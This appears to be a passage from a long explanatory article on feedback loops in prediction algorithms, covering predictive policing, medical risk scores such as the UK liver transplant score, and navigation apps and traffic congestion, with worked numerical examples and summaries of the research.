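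| Weight on discovered incidents | A's share, crime rates 10 and 9 | A's share, crime rates 10 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52.6% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 53.9% | 73.2% |
| 90% | 63.6% | 91.1% |
| 99% | 91.8% | 99.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first row is the correct split. With equal weights, the error is small, at least for similar districts. The runaway result occurs only when almost all records come from patrols. The error grows when crime rates differ more, and Ensign and colleagues point out that this is when a police force has the most to gain from prediction.

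They also tested the correction on PredPol's algorithm by filtering its input records and leaving its internal workings alone. Without the filter, the split of patrols varied wildly between simulated years and did not settle at the right level. With the filter, it still fluctuated a lot, but around the right level.

All of this assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues say their correction might fail if reporting rates differ. In a simulation based on Bogotá, Akpinar and colleagues fed a prediction model only victims' reports, and it placed too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom call the police. Discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover can't fix that error, because patrols didn't cause it.

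### Drug records in Oakland

The concern about feedback became prominent with *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016). Lum and Isaac needed an estimate of crime that did not come from the police, and chose drug use because health surveys measure it. They combined the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population, a set of simulated residents matching Oakland's demographics. The resulting map showed drug use spread fairly evenly across the city, but police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

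Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were about the same. This first result shows an algorithm reproducing an existing bias. It involves no feedback, because the simulated patrols added nothing to the records.

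For the second result, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those incidents to the data. The predicted crime rate in targeted squares then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. They write that such software "is predicting future policing, not future crime." But they chose the 20% figure rather than measuring it, so the simulation shows the direction of the effect but gives little information about its size.

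In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum and Isaac respond to critics. Some critics said that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. Lum and Isaac reply that their data included incidents without an arrest. Critics also said that people don't always take drugs at home. Lum and Isaac reply that about 65% of the incidents were for possession and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings.

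The third objection, that PredPol doesn't predict drug crime, is the most serious. Lum and Isaac answer that their argument applies to any police records that misrepresent where crime occurs. They are right about bias in the records, but the runaway loop depends on how many of the records come from patrols. Drug offences are an extreme case because they rarely have a victim who calls the police. Burglary and car theft belong much higher in the table above.

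The Markup (2021), an American news outlet, noted that the Oakland study did not involve actual predictions. Its own investigation, summarized in *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software*, covered more than 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had delivered to dozens of law enforcement agencies. It found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods that the software targeted and those it did not. A comparison of neighbourhoods can't show whether those differences came from a feedback loop, older bias in the records, or real differences in reported crime.

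### The Los Angeles trials

Mohler and colleagues tested the algorithm on real patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the algorithm and a crime analyst separately mapped the squares where they predicted burglary, car theft or theft from vehicles. Officers received one of the two maps at random and did not know that there were two kinds. They patrolled the marked squares whenever they had time. The trial covered 510 days across the three divisions.

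The algorithm predicted crime better than the analysts did. Its squares contained 4.2% of the target crimes on the days officers used them, compared with 2.2% for the analysts' maps. Mohler and colleagues report that patrols using the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes per division per week, while patrols using the analysts' maps had no significant effect.

That second finding is much weaker because it compares days when officers spent more time in the marked squares with days when they spent less. The draw randomized the maps but not the patrol time, which depended on how much time officers had between calls. Officers have less free time on days with a lot of crime, so crime could be lower on days with more patrolling even if the patrols deterred nobody.

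Comparing the two kinds of day directly avoids this problem and shows hardly any difference in crime. In the Foothill division there were 346 target crimes on the 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood the averages were 8.7 and 8.9 a day. With numbers this small, a true difference of a few percent could easily go undetected. In a later paper, two of the same researchers concede that the data are too imprecise to show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did. Five of the original trial's seven authors were founders or advisers of PredPol.

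*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on days when the algorithm chose the squares marked for patrol with arrests on days when it did not. It found no significant difference in the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested, and total arrests were no higher on the algorithm's days. Inside the marked squares, arrests and recorded crime both roughly doubled when the algorithm chose them, while arrests per crime stayed level in two divisions and fell in the third.

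This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests much more skewed than the analysts' maps already did. It can't reveal a bias that both maps shared, and Brantingham and colleagues say it doesn't show whether the arrests were fair. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

The trial was also a poor test for a feedback loop. It targeted crimes that victims usually report, and the map used each day was chosen at random, so both kinds of patrol added to the same records. A loop that takes years to build up would barely show in the results. Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to this design and say that "pessimism may be warranted" if a force predicts arrests or offences that officers can choose whether to pursue.

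### When patrols prevent crime

The urn model assumes that patrols find crime without preventing any. If patrols do prevent crime, a balancing loop appears. Patrols reduce crime in a square, police record fewer crimes there, and the program sends officers elsewhere.

In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) found signs of both kinds of loop in a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019, the police added two types of burglary to the crimes that the software predicted, which changed the squares on the officers' maps. The software kept calculating the old squares but didn't show them to anyone, so Jabri could compare squares that officers were told to patrol with similar squares that they weren't told to patrol.

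Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 marked squares, with no evidence that it moved to nearby areas. Recorded traffic incidents seem to have risen, but the evidence is only suggestive. Racial disparities in arrests widened. For serious violent crime, this was because arrests of white people fell, while arrests of Black people for traffic incidents appear to have increased.

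This finding doesn't contradict the Los Angeles result, because Jabri compared marked squares with unmarked ones, while Brantingham and colleagues compared two ways of marking them. Extra patrols may affect groups differently however the locations are chosen.

Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which types of crime a force enters into the software. In this jurisdiction, the data included robbery, assault and vehicle theft but not traffic incidents, so the extra traffic incidents did not attract more patrols. A force that added them would create a reinforcing loop. The balancing loop also has a drawback, because if patrols have made a square quiet, the software will eventually send officers elsewhere as the numbers fall, and crime may return.

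### Which forces still use it

Most forces that give up prediction software still have to decide where to send patrols, and the practical alternative is often ordinary hot spot maps. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulating 300 days of patrols in Baltimore, which began using prediction software around 2018. They found feedback loops under both methods. PredPol's algorithm was more accurate and, on average, less biased over that period, but its bias grew faster and might overtake that of the hot spot maps in a longer simulation.

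In some of the simulations, the feedback loop increasingly sent officers to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. The loop amplifies whatever imbalance the records contain, and that imbalance varies from city to city. Semsar and colleagues therefore recommend that each city run such simulations on its own data. Their simulations included no real patrols, so they can't show how residents or officers would respond.

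Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020. That year Santa Cruz, California, where the company began, became the first US city to ban predictive policing. According to *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), by the American think tank R Street Institute, prediction is now rarely sold as a separate product but remains part of larger ones. The company SoundThinking took over Geolitica's clients and sells prediction as part of a wider package. The institute considers the approach promising but unproven, and advises police forces to adopt it only with independent testing and regular audits for bias.

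British police are still trying crime prediction. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a West Midlands Police model for predicting knife crime as a system in use. It warns that arrests are a poor measure of offending and that there is little research on how accurate crime prediction maps are.

The European Union's AI Act has banned some predictive policing since February 2025. According to the R Street Institute, the ban covers systems that forecast criminal behaviour by profiling individuals. PredPol's algorithm instead scores squares on a map using the type, place and time of past crimes. By that description, the ban doesn't cover the kind of system in which Ensign and colleagues found the runaway feedback loop.

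## Medical risk scores that change the outcomes they predict

Hospitals use medical risk scores to estimate, for example, a patient's chance of dying or developing kidney failure. A score can change the outcome it predicts, because doctors may act on the prediction before the outcome occurs. The goal is better health for patients, but developers usually judge a score by its accuracy, meaning how well its predictions match what later happens. Once doctors act on a score, its accuracy can fall as patients' health improves, or rise as their health worsens.

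### Predictions that defeat or fulfil themselves

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes both directions with hypothetical patients. In one example, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will probably have a dangerous drop in blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the drop does not happen. The prediction was right about what would have happened without treatment, but it looks like a false alarm in the records. The better the treatment works, the less accurate the model appears, so a hospital may stop using a model that is saving lives.

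The other example involves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital reserves ECMO for patients with a predicted chance of at least 10%, so this patient doesn't get it and dies. When developers retrain the model on records from 2020 to 2025, the predicted chance for such patients falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the new records contain no evidence of this because none of these patients received it.

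The sepsis warning creates a balancing loop, and the ECMO rule creates a reinforcing one. Someone who judged them only by their accuracy would draw the wrong conclusion about both.

### How a model can stay accurate while harming patients

Retraining makes the harm in the ECMO example worse, but a model that never changes can also do harm while its accuracy holds up or improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a common measure of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC). For a model that predicts survival, the AUC is the share of all possible pairs of one patient who survived and one who died in which the model gave the survivor the better chance, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

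In their example, a medical centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer people with end-stage cancer because the treatment has side effects. It decides to treat only those who a model predicts will survive for six months. The model uses the tumour's past growth rate, since patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit.

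The numbers in this table are invented. There are 100 patients of each kind. Radiotherapy keeps 20 of the 100 with fast-growing tumours alive past six months but makes no difference to the others.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | Total deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (before the model) | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Slow-growing only (the model's rule) | 60 | 20 | 120 | 0.71 |
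| Fast-growing only | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |

The model's rule causes 20 extra deaths and raises the AUC from 0.60 to 0.71. The AUC rises because the group with the worse prognosis now does even worse, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. Treating only the fast-growing tumours would use just as little radiotherapy without any extra deaths, but a hospital that compared the two rules by AUC would choose the model's rule.

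The opposite happens in the sepsis example. Suppose that, without early treatment, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients go into shock. If treatment halves the number of shock cases in the high-risk group, the total falls from 50 to 30, and the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60.

The theorem covers a deliberately simple setting:

- A single feature, such as tumour growth, divides patients into two groups.
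- Before the model, doctors treated everyone or no one.
- Afterwards they treat only patients whose predicted chance is above a threshold, which includes one group and excludes the other.
- The mix of patients stays the same, and neither group's outcome is certain.

Only one group's treatment changes under these conditions, so any change in the AUC comes from that group. If doctors reserve a treatment for patients with a good prognosis, and the treatment makes neither group worse off, the AUC can't fall. The rule still does harm if it takes an effective treatment away from the other group. This result holds however accurate the model was on past records.

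A rise in the AUC can therefore be good or bad news, depending on what doctors did before and whom they treat now:

| Patients treated under the new rule | Treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good prognosis | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Good prognosis | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad prognosis | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad prognosis | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

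Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer this as a way to look for harm after a hospital has introduced a model without a proper trial. They don't recommend it for approving new models.

Another test of accuracy, calibration, would expose the problem in the radiotherapy example. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival, 40% survive. The model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived under the new rule. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where treatment has no effect. A calibrated model must therefore lose its calibration if its use improves or worsens outcomes.

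Researchers check calibration much less often than the AUC, though, and retraining removes the miscalibration that could warn them. A model retrained on the new records would predict 20% for fast-growing tumours and be well calibrated, but the rule would still deny those patients treatment.

The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. In simulations with treatment effects of ordinary size, some harmful rules raised the AUC by more than 0.1. Real doctors seldom treat everyone or no one before a model is introduced, and they may overrule its advice. The closest real example in the paper is the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment that probably won't help. If the treatment is futile, withholding it benefits them. But the score doesn't show whether treatment is futile, because it predicts how patients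 will fare, not how much difference treatment would make.

A randomized trial can show whether using a risk model improves patients' outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Balcarcel and colleagues agree, but warn that a trial can take years and the model may be out of date by the end. The main alternative is a model that predicts each patient's outcome with and without treatment. This requires either data from treatment trials or strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others.

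### Retraining on records that earlier models changed

Developers usually respond to falling accuracy by retraining a model on recent data. Akhil Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated what happens when earlier predictions have already affected those data. They used data from 130,000 intensive care admissions at two hospital systems in New York and Boston, according to OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023). The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days.

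In the first scenario, doctors acted on a model's predictions of death, and developers then retrained the model on the resulting records. Gotkine (2023) reports in *No Universally Effective Model-Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* that one retraining reduced the model's specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, by 9% to 39%. The researchers held sensitivity, the share of deaths the model catches, at 90%.

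Suppose the original model correctly cleared 800 of every 1,000 survivors and raised false alarms for the other 200. A 9% loss would increase the false alarms to 272, and a 39% loss to 512. The loss occurs because successful treatment adds records of patients who had alarming signs but survived. A retrained model gives those signs less weight, so it has to flag many more people to catch the same share of deaths.

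A model can also spoil the data for a different one. In the second scenario, doctors used a model that predicted kidney injury, and developers then used the later records to build a model that predicted death. The new model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). In the third scenario, a hospital used both models at once, and each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, according to I.M. Matters (2023). The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* quotes the researchers' conclusion that "any naively deployed model can disrupt the function of current and future models".

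The admissions were real but the doctors' responses were simulated, so the size of these losses depends on assumptions about how often doctors act and how well treatment works. Lower accuracy also does not necessarily mean harm to patients. In the first scenario, the data became misleading because the model had helped doctors save people. Patients could be harmed later if staff stop trusting a model that raises too many false alarms, or if its replacement misses patients who still need treatment.

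### The UK's liver transplant score

Since 20 March 2018, the UK has used a statistical score to decide which adults on the national waiting list get the first offer of most livers from brain-dead donors. Before then, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre ranked its own patients by need. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the aims of the change as gaining more years of life from donated livers and reducing deaths on the waiting list.

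When a liver becomes available, the Transplant Benefit Score combines two predictions for each suitable patient:

benefit = years alive with this liver − years alive without a transplant

Both terms cover only the next five years. The patient with the highest score normally gets the first offer.

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, a 2024 paper from the transplant service by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes how the service chose this formula. They estimated the two predictions from the national transplant registry. They then used a separate set of records to simulate ranking patients by survival without a transplant, by survival after one, and by the difference between the two. Ranking by the difference performed best when they compared waiting-list deaths and years of life.

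Early results supported the choice, as deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years and survival after a transplant did not get worse. The longer record is less clear. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list was 10% to 11% before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since. The pandemic disrupted transplants, and the list also grew. The British Liver Trust (2023), a charity, reported that 50% more adults were waiting in August 2023 than in 2019/20. The score determines which patients are harmed by the shortage of livers, though it did not cause the shortage.

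### Younger patients and the five-year limit

The British Liver Trust was responding to a BBC report that young people waited four times longer for a liver. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by patient groups, quotes modelling from *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* (2024) that is consistent with that report. In the modelling, the score predicted more benefit for older patients, including some not ill enough to qualify for the UK list, than for many younger patients with severe disease.

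Part of the explanation is the five-year limit, as two invented patients show:

| Years of life | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, without a transplant | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Next five years, with a transplant | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Benefit that the score counts | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Benefit over a whole lifetime | 31 | 13 |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain 18 more years from it. The fault is in the measure, because the scheme's stated goal is years of life but the score counts only the first five. This fault would exist even if every prediction were perfect and the score had no effect on later data.

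The designers set the limit because they lacked longer-term data at the time. PSC Support and the other charities argue that such data now exist and that the score should give more weight to later years. Counting a whole lifetime would move older patients down the list, and more of them would die waiting. The present scheme evened out death rates across age groups.

The score also omits quality of life. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in people in their twenties or thirties. One patient in the charities' statement waited over three years and became too ill to work. Such suffering has little effect on survival predictions unless it brings death closer.

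### Liver cancer and the records of past decisions

Past treatment decisions affect the other half of the formula, survival without a transplant. Nobody can observe how long a transplant recipient would have lived without the surgery, so developers must estimate it from people who were still waiting. But doctors had already chosen some of the most urgent patients for transplants. If few members of a certain group died on the list because doctors used to move them quickly to surgery, a model can underestimate that group's need. Statistical corrections for this depend on the records containing whatever made doctors consider a patient urgent.

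Liver cancer is difficult for any such score because many patients' livers still work fairly well, and the main danger is that the tumour will grow too far for a transplant to help. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), a letter to *The Lancet*, criticized the score's results and called for more transparency. The charities cite this letter when they describe an "unintended consequence" for patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common liver cancer. The service adjusted the score in response to the problem, but in April 2025 the charities were still asking whether the change had worked. It is unclear how much of the problem came from past decisions in the data and how much from measuring only survival.

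A year after the letter, Allen and colleagues defended the scheme by pointing to fewer deaths on the waiting list, and said that the service investigates signs that the scheme disadvantages particular patients. The drop in deaths is a strong argument for the score, but it doesn't rebut the complaint, because total deaths can fall while one group does worse.

The service had already re-estimated the score in October 2022. In May 2023 it removed the effect of one factor, whether a patient without cancer was in hospital, although it was statistically significant. Being in hospital reflects a doctor's decision to admit the patient as well as how ill the patient is, so such a factor can predict survival well and still be a questionable basis for ranking. Any new estimate that includes patients listed since 2018 also relies on records that the score has affected, as in Vaid's simulation.

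A committee reviewed the whole scheme in 2025. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement from that September, the draft report recommended:

- a simpler score based on need, including quality of life
- no use of age as an unadjusted factor
- extra points for certain diagnoses
- an appeals process
- a tool for calculating scores

The statement also included a complaint that some changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made. A score based on need would bring back an old trade-off, since the patients in most danger do not always gain the most from a transplant. In the December 2025 *Medical Director Bulletin*, the service's medical director, Manas (2025), announced that the review was complete. Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the *Lancet* letter, was to help lead its implementation.

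### Cost as a stand-in for need

A score can also do serious harm without any feedback loop. In the United States, health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The programme was meant to help the people who most needed care, but the algorithm scored patients by how much their care was predicted to cost in the following year.

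The algorithm didn't use race as an input, and it predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 less a year, partly because they faced more obstacles to getting care. Accurate predictions of cost therefore understated Black patients' needs. At the score that led to automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8.

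This error was present in the first prediction. Obermeyer and colleagues also checked whether the programme was changing the health data they used to judge the algorithm, and ruled out a large effect. To estimate the size of the bias, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

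The researchers then trained new algorithms on the same kind of data to predict different things. When the algorithm predicted total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group were Black, and when it predicted chronic illnesses that flared up during the year, 26.7% were. The second algorithm was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first. That difference matters to an insurer that wants to save money, but it matters little if the goal is to help the sickest. According to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, changing what the algorithm predicted reduced the bias by 84%.

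Counting illnesses can miss undiagnosed ones in people who rarely see a doctor, but blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were in worse health than white patients with the same score. Human judgement corrected little of the bias. Doctors could consider patients with lower scores for the programme, and 19.2% of those who enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Enrolling the patients predicted to have the most chronic illnesses would have raised the share to 29.2%.

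## Navigation apps and traffic congestion

A navigation app such as Google Maps or Waze estimates how long each route will take in current traffic and normally recommends the fastest. It measures one driver's travel time, but the broader goal is short trips for drivers as a group and quiet, safe streets for people who live along the route. Each driver who follows the advice adds a car to the recommended road, so advice that is best for each individual can slow everyone down. Google Maps alone had more than 2 billion monthly users in 2022, according to *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023).

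### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road can make every trip slower. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End each morning, and each can go through junction A or junction B:

| Road | Travel time in minutes |
|---|---|
| Start to A | Number of drivers on it ÷ 100 |
| A to End | 45 |
| Start to B | 45 |
| B to End | Number of drivers on it ÷ 100 |

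The two routes are equally good, so the drivers split evenly. With 2,000 on each route, every trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes, and nobody can save time by switching.

Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to go from Start to A, across the link to B and on to End needs only about 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. Other drivers notice and do the same. The road from Start to A takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 drivers on it, so it is always faster than the 45-minute road from Start to B. For the same reason, crossing the link from A and driving on from B is always faster than taking the 45-minute road from A to End. All 4,000 drivers end up on the link route, and every trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so no one has a reason to switch.

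The free link adds 15 minutes to each driver's trip, or 1,000 hours a morning in total. A planner who could assign routes would send only 500 drivers over the link and 1,750 along each old route. The 500 would need 45 minutes and the others 67.5, for an average of 64.7. An app that gives each driver the fastest route can't maintain that split, because it would send the other 3,500 drivers over the link too.

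### The 4/3 bound

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved a limit on this kind of loss in *How bad is selfish routing?* (2002). Suppose the delay on every road rises linearly with traffic, so each extra car on a given road adds the same amount of time. If all drivers take their own fastest routes, their total travel time is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total. Economists and computer scientists call the ratio of these two totals the price of anarchy. In the example above, it is 80/64.7, or about 1.24.

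A simpler case reaches the limit. In it, 1,000 drivers choose between a wide road that always takes 10 minutes and a narrow one that takes 1 minute for every 100 cars on it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so everyone takes it and the trip takes 10 minutes. If half the drivers took the wide road, the other half would need only 5 minutes, and the average would be 7.5 minutes.

The bound holds for road networks of any size and shape, but real delays are not linear and hardly rise on a quiet road but rise steeply on a nearly full one. *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* (Cabannes, 2022) uses a standard formula in which the extra delay grows with the fourth power of traffic. If the narrow road takes 10 × (cars/1,000)⁴ minutes, everyone still uses it and needs 10 minutes. The best split would put about 669 drivers on it and cut the average to 4.65 minutes,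 so the ratio is 2.15.

The bound also compares selfish routing with an ideal plan, not with traffic before apps existed. Drivers looked for the fastest route then too, but with worse information. Whether better information helps depends on what they did without it, as Cabannes shows with 100 cars on a small Braess network. Once enough drivers have an app, traffic is the same whichever routes drivers knew without one, and by the formulas given there, a trip takes 3.75 units of time. Before apps, trips took 4.25 units if drivers knew only the route over the link, so everyone gains, but 3.5 units if they knew only the two old routes, so everyone loses.

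### Models of Los Angeles

Cabannes worked in Alexandre Bayen's group at the University of California, Berkeley, which has modelled what happens as more drivers use apps. In these models, drivers with an app take the fastest route, while most others keep to highways and other main roads. Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen modelled Los Angeles this way in *Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications* (2016). *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) covers the I-210 highway through nearby Pasadena and the smaller roads beside it.

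| Model | Road network | Share of drivers with an app | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Integration of Information Patterns* | I-210 and parallel roads in Pasadena | Rising from 0% | Travel times on all routes become equal at about 17% |
| Thai and colleagues | Los Angeles | Varied | Shorter trips on average, but far more traffic on small roads |
| Cabannes | Los Angeles | 0% to 100% | The time that an average driver could save by switching routes falls steadily to zero |

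Apps therefore push traffic towards the state in which no driver can gain by switching routes. In the Braess example, that state produced the 80-minute trip. On a real network, it may be better or worse than what came before, and in the Los Angeles model it was better for drivers overall.

GPS routing can shift congestion onto small roads. Thai and colleagues, quoted in Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018), report that traffic on low-capacity roads could triple while traffic on high-capacity roads fell by only 10%. Highways carry so many cars that diverting a small fraction of them can fill a residential street.

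Shortcuts also stop saving time as more people learn of them. For one journey across Cabannes' Los Angeles model, nearly all app users took the same side route until 35% of drivers had an app, by which point the route was as slow as the alternatives.

### Swings between routes

A driver who acts on slightly old information may join a road that has already filled up. Suppose two identical roads lead into a city, and 1,000 drivers set out in each period. Each road takes 10 minutes, plus 1 minute for every 100 cars on it, so an even split gives 15-minute trips. A navigation app reports travel times from the previous period. Eighty per cent of drivers follow it, and the rest split evenly between the two roads.

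If the left road was slightly slower last time, 900 drivers now go right and 100 go left. The right road takes 19 minutes and the left one 11, so the app sends the next 800 drivers left, and the imbalance reverses. The swings continue, and the average trip takes 18.2 minutes. If a share p of drivers follows the app, the average is 15 + 5p² minutes. The swings add 12 seconds to the average trip when 20% of drivers follow the app and 5 minutes when everyone does. This is a balancing feedback loop that corrects too late and overshoots.

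Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2024), in *Impact on Traffic of Route Recommendations*, found the same risk in a more general model, where delayed recommendations can make traffic unstable. Traffic can settle down when recommendations are up to date, though it may flow less efficiently if many drivers follow them. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2024), in *Navigation Systems May Deteriorate Stability in Traffic Networks*, similarly warn that navigation systems may make traffic less stable, based on a model in which drivers imitate earlier drivers' choices.

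Frequent updates seem to keep the problem small. Cabannes ran a detailed simulation of the I-210 area with over 75,000 vehicles entering each hour and travel times updated every minute. As the share of app users on one journey rose from 10% to 90%, the time drivers could have saved by switching routes generally fell. It rose slightly at 30%, 50%, 80% and 90% because the simulated app did not account for the effect of its own advice. Real drivers also ignore some recommendations, which should reduce the swings further.

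### Traffic on local streets

Even if traffic settles and drivers save time, the fastest route may run past a school. According to Cabannes, route calculations consider how many cars a street can carry in an hour, but not how many its designers expected in a day. For a local street in an American city, designers expect fewer than 700 cars a day.

Traffic data from I-210 fit the models. Between 2013 and 2017, rush-hour traffic leaving the highway rose by half at one exit and tripled at another, and Google Maps commonly suggested routes through both. From 2014 to 2015, trips on four alternative routes came to take about 20% longer, or roughly five more minutes, while the trip on the highway stayed at about 15 minutes. New drivers may have replaced those who left the highway, or too few may have left to make a difference.

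These data don't show which drivers used an app or where they were going, and Cabannes thinks local growth explains part of the increase. Measuring the effect of apps would require records of whole journeys. The app companies have these records, but Cabannes knew of no traffic authority in the United States or Europe that had them.

Cities have mostly responded by making shortcuts slower or closing them. In early 2018, residents of Baxter Street in Los Angeles, one of the steepest streets in America, complained that apps were sending drivers there who couldn't handle the slope. Some cars spun into gardens. That May, the city made two blocks one-way so that through traffic could no longer drive uphill. In the Sherman Oaks neighbourhood, residents put up their own "no turn" signs.

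Fremont, near San Francisco, added stop signs, speed bumps and rush-hour turn bans, and changed its traffic signals, but the affected neighbourhood still had heavy traffic. Nearby Pleasanton had more success. Through traffic made up 84% of the cars on one of its streets in 2016, and the first measures to slow drivers cut that traffic by 60%. But Pleasanton was already fighting through traffic in 2000, before navigation apps, so apps are not the only cause.

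### Leonia's road closures

Leonia, New Jersey, a town of about 9,200 people, lies a mile west of the George Washington Bridge into New York. Drivers had used it as a shortcut for decades, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018), but officials said apps had made the traffic much worse. Mayor Judah Zeigler said traffic on Fort Lee Road had risen from 4,000 to 14,000 vehicles a day between 2014 and 2017. Cabannes puts the design limit for such a road at 6,300.

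In January 2018, Leonia closed 60 streets during rush hours to outsiders with no business in town. The police chief helped persuade navigation companies to mark the streets as off limits, and Daily Voice reported that this worked. The borough's attorney later told News 12 New Jersey that Leonia had never enforced the ban, so the change to the apps may have been responsible for much of the ban's effect.

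The closures also had side effects. Local businesses complained of losing customers, and dozens of residents of neighbouring Englewood criticized the closures at a council meeting, Olohan reported in *Controversial move to ban bridge traffic draws rebuke*. One commuter sued. In August 2018 a judge declared the ordinances void because the state's transport department had not approved them, according to an opinion published by New Jersey Courts. Leonia passed revised versions in September, but in October the judge told it to cover its signs and stop enforcing the restrictions, according to The Press Group's *Englewood ‘In Limbo’ as Leonia Street Fight Continues*. The state's transport commissioner rejected Leonia's ordinances in 2020.

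*Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (2018) quotes Kelcie Ralph, a planning researcher at Rutgers University, who suggested a legal alternative. Leonia could use barriers, narrower roads and one-way streets to make driving through it "so slow and so much of a pain" that apps would stop recommending the route.

Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, calculated how much slower Leonia's streets would have to be to keep navigation apps from routing highway traffic through the town. They estimated that it takes 4 minutes to drive through Leonia, so an app would send drivers that way once traffic on the highway fell below about 31 miles per hour. If the town could add up to 25% to the travel time on any street, it could lower that threshold to 26 miles per hour, and with up to 75% it could lower it to 19. In a severe jam, the shortcut would still be faster. Residents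 would also have slower trips every day, since speed bumps slow them as well as commuters.

### How much time rerouting saves

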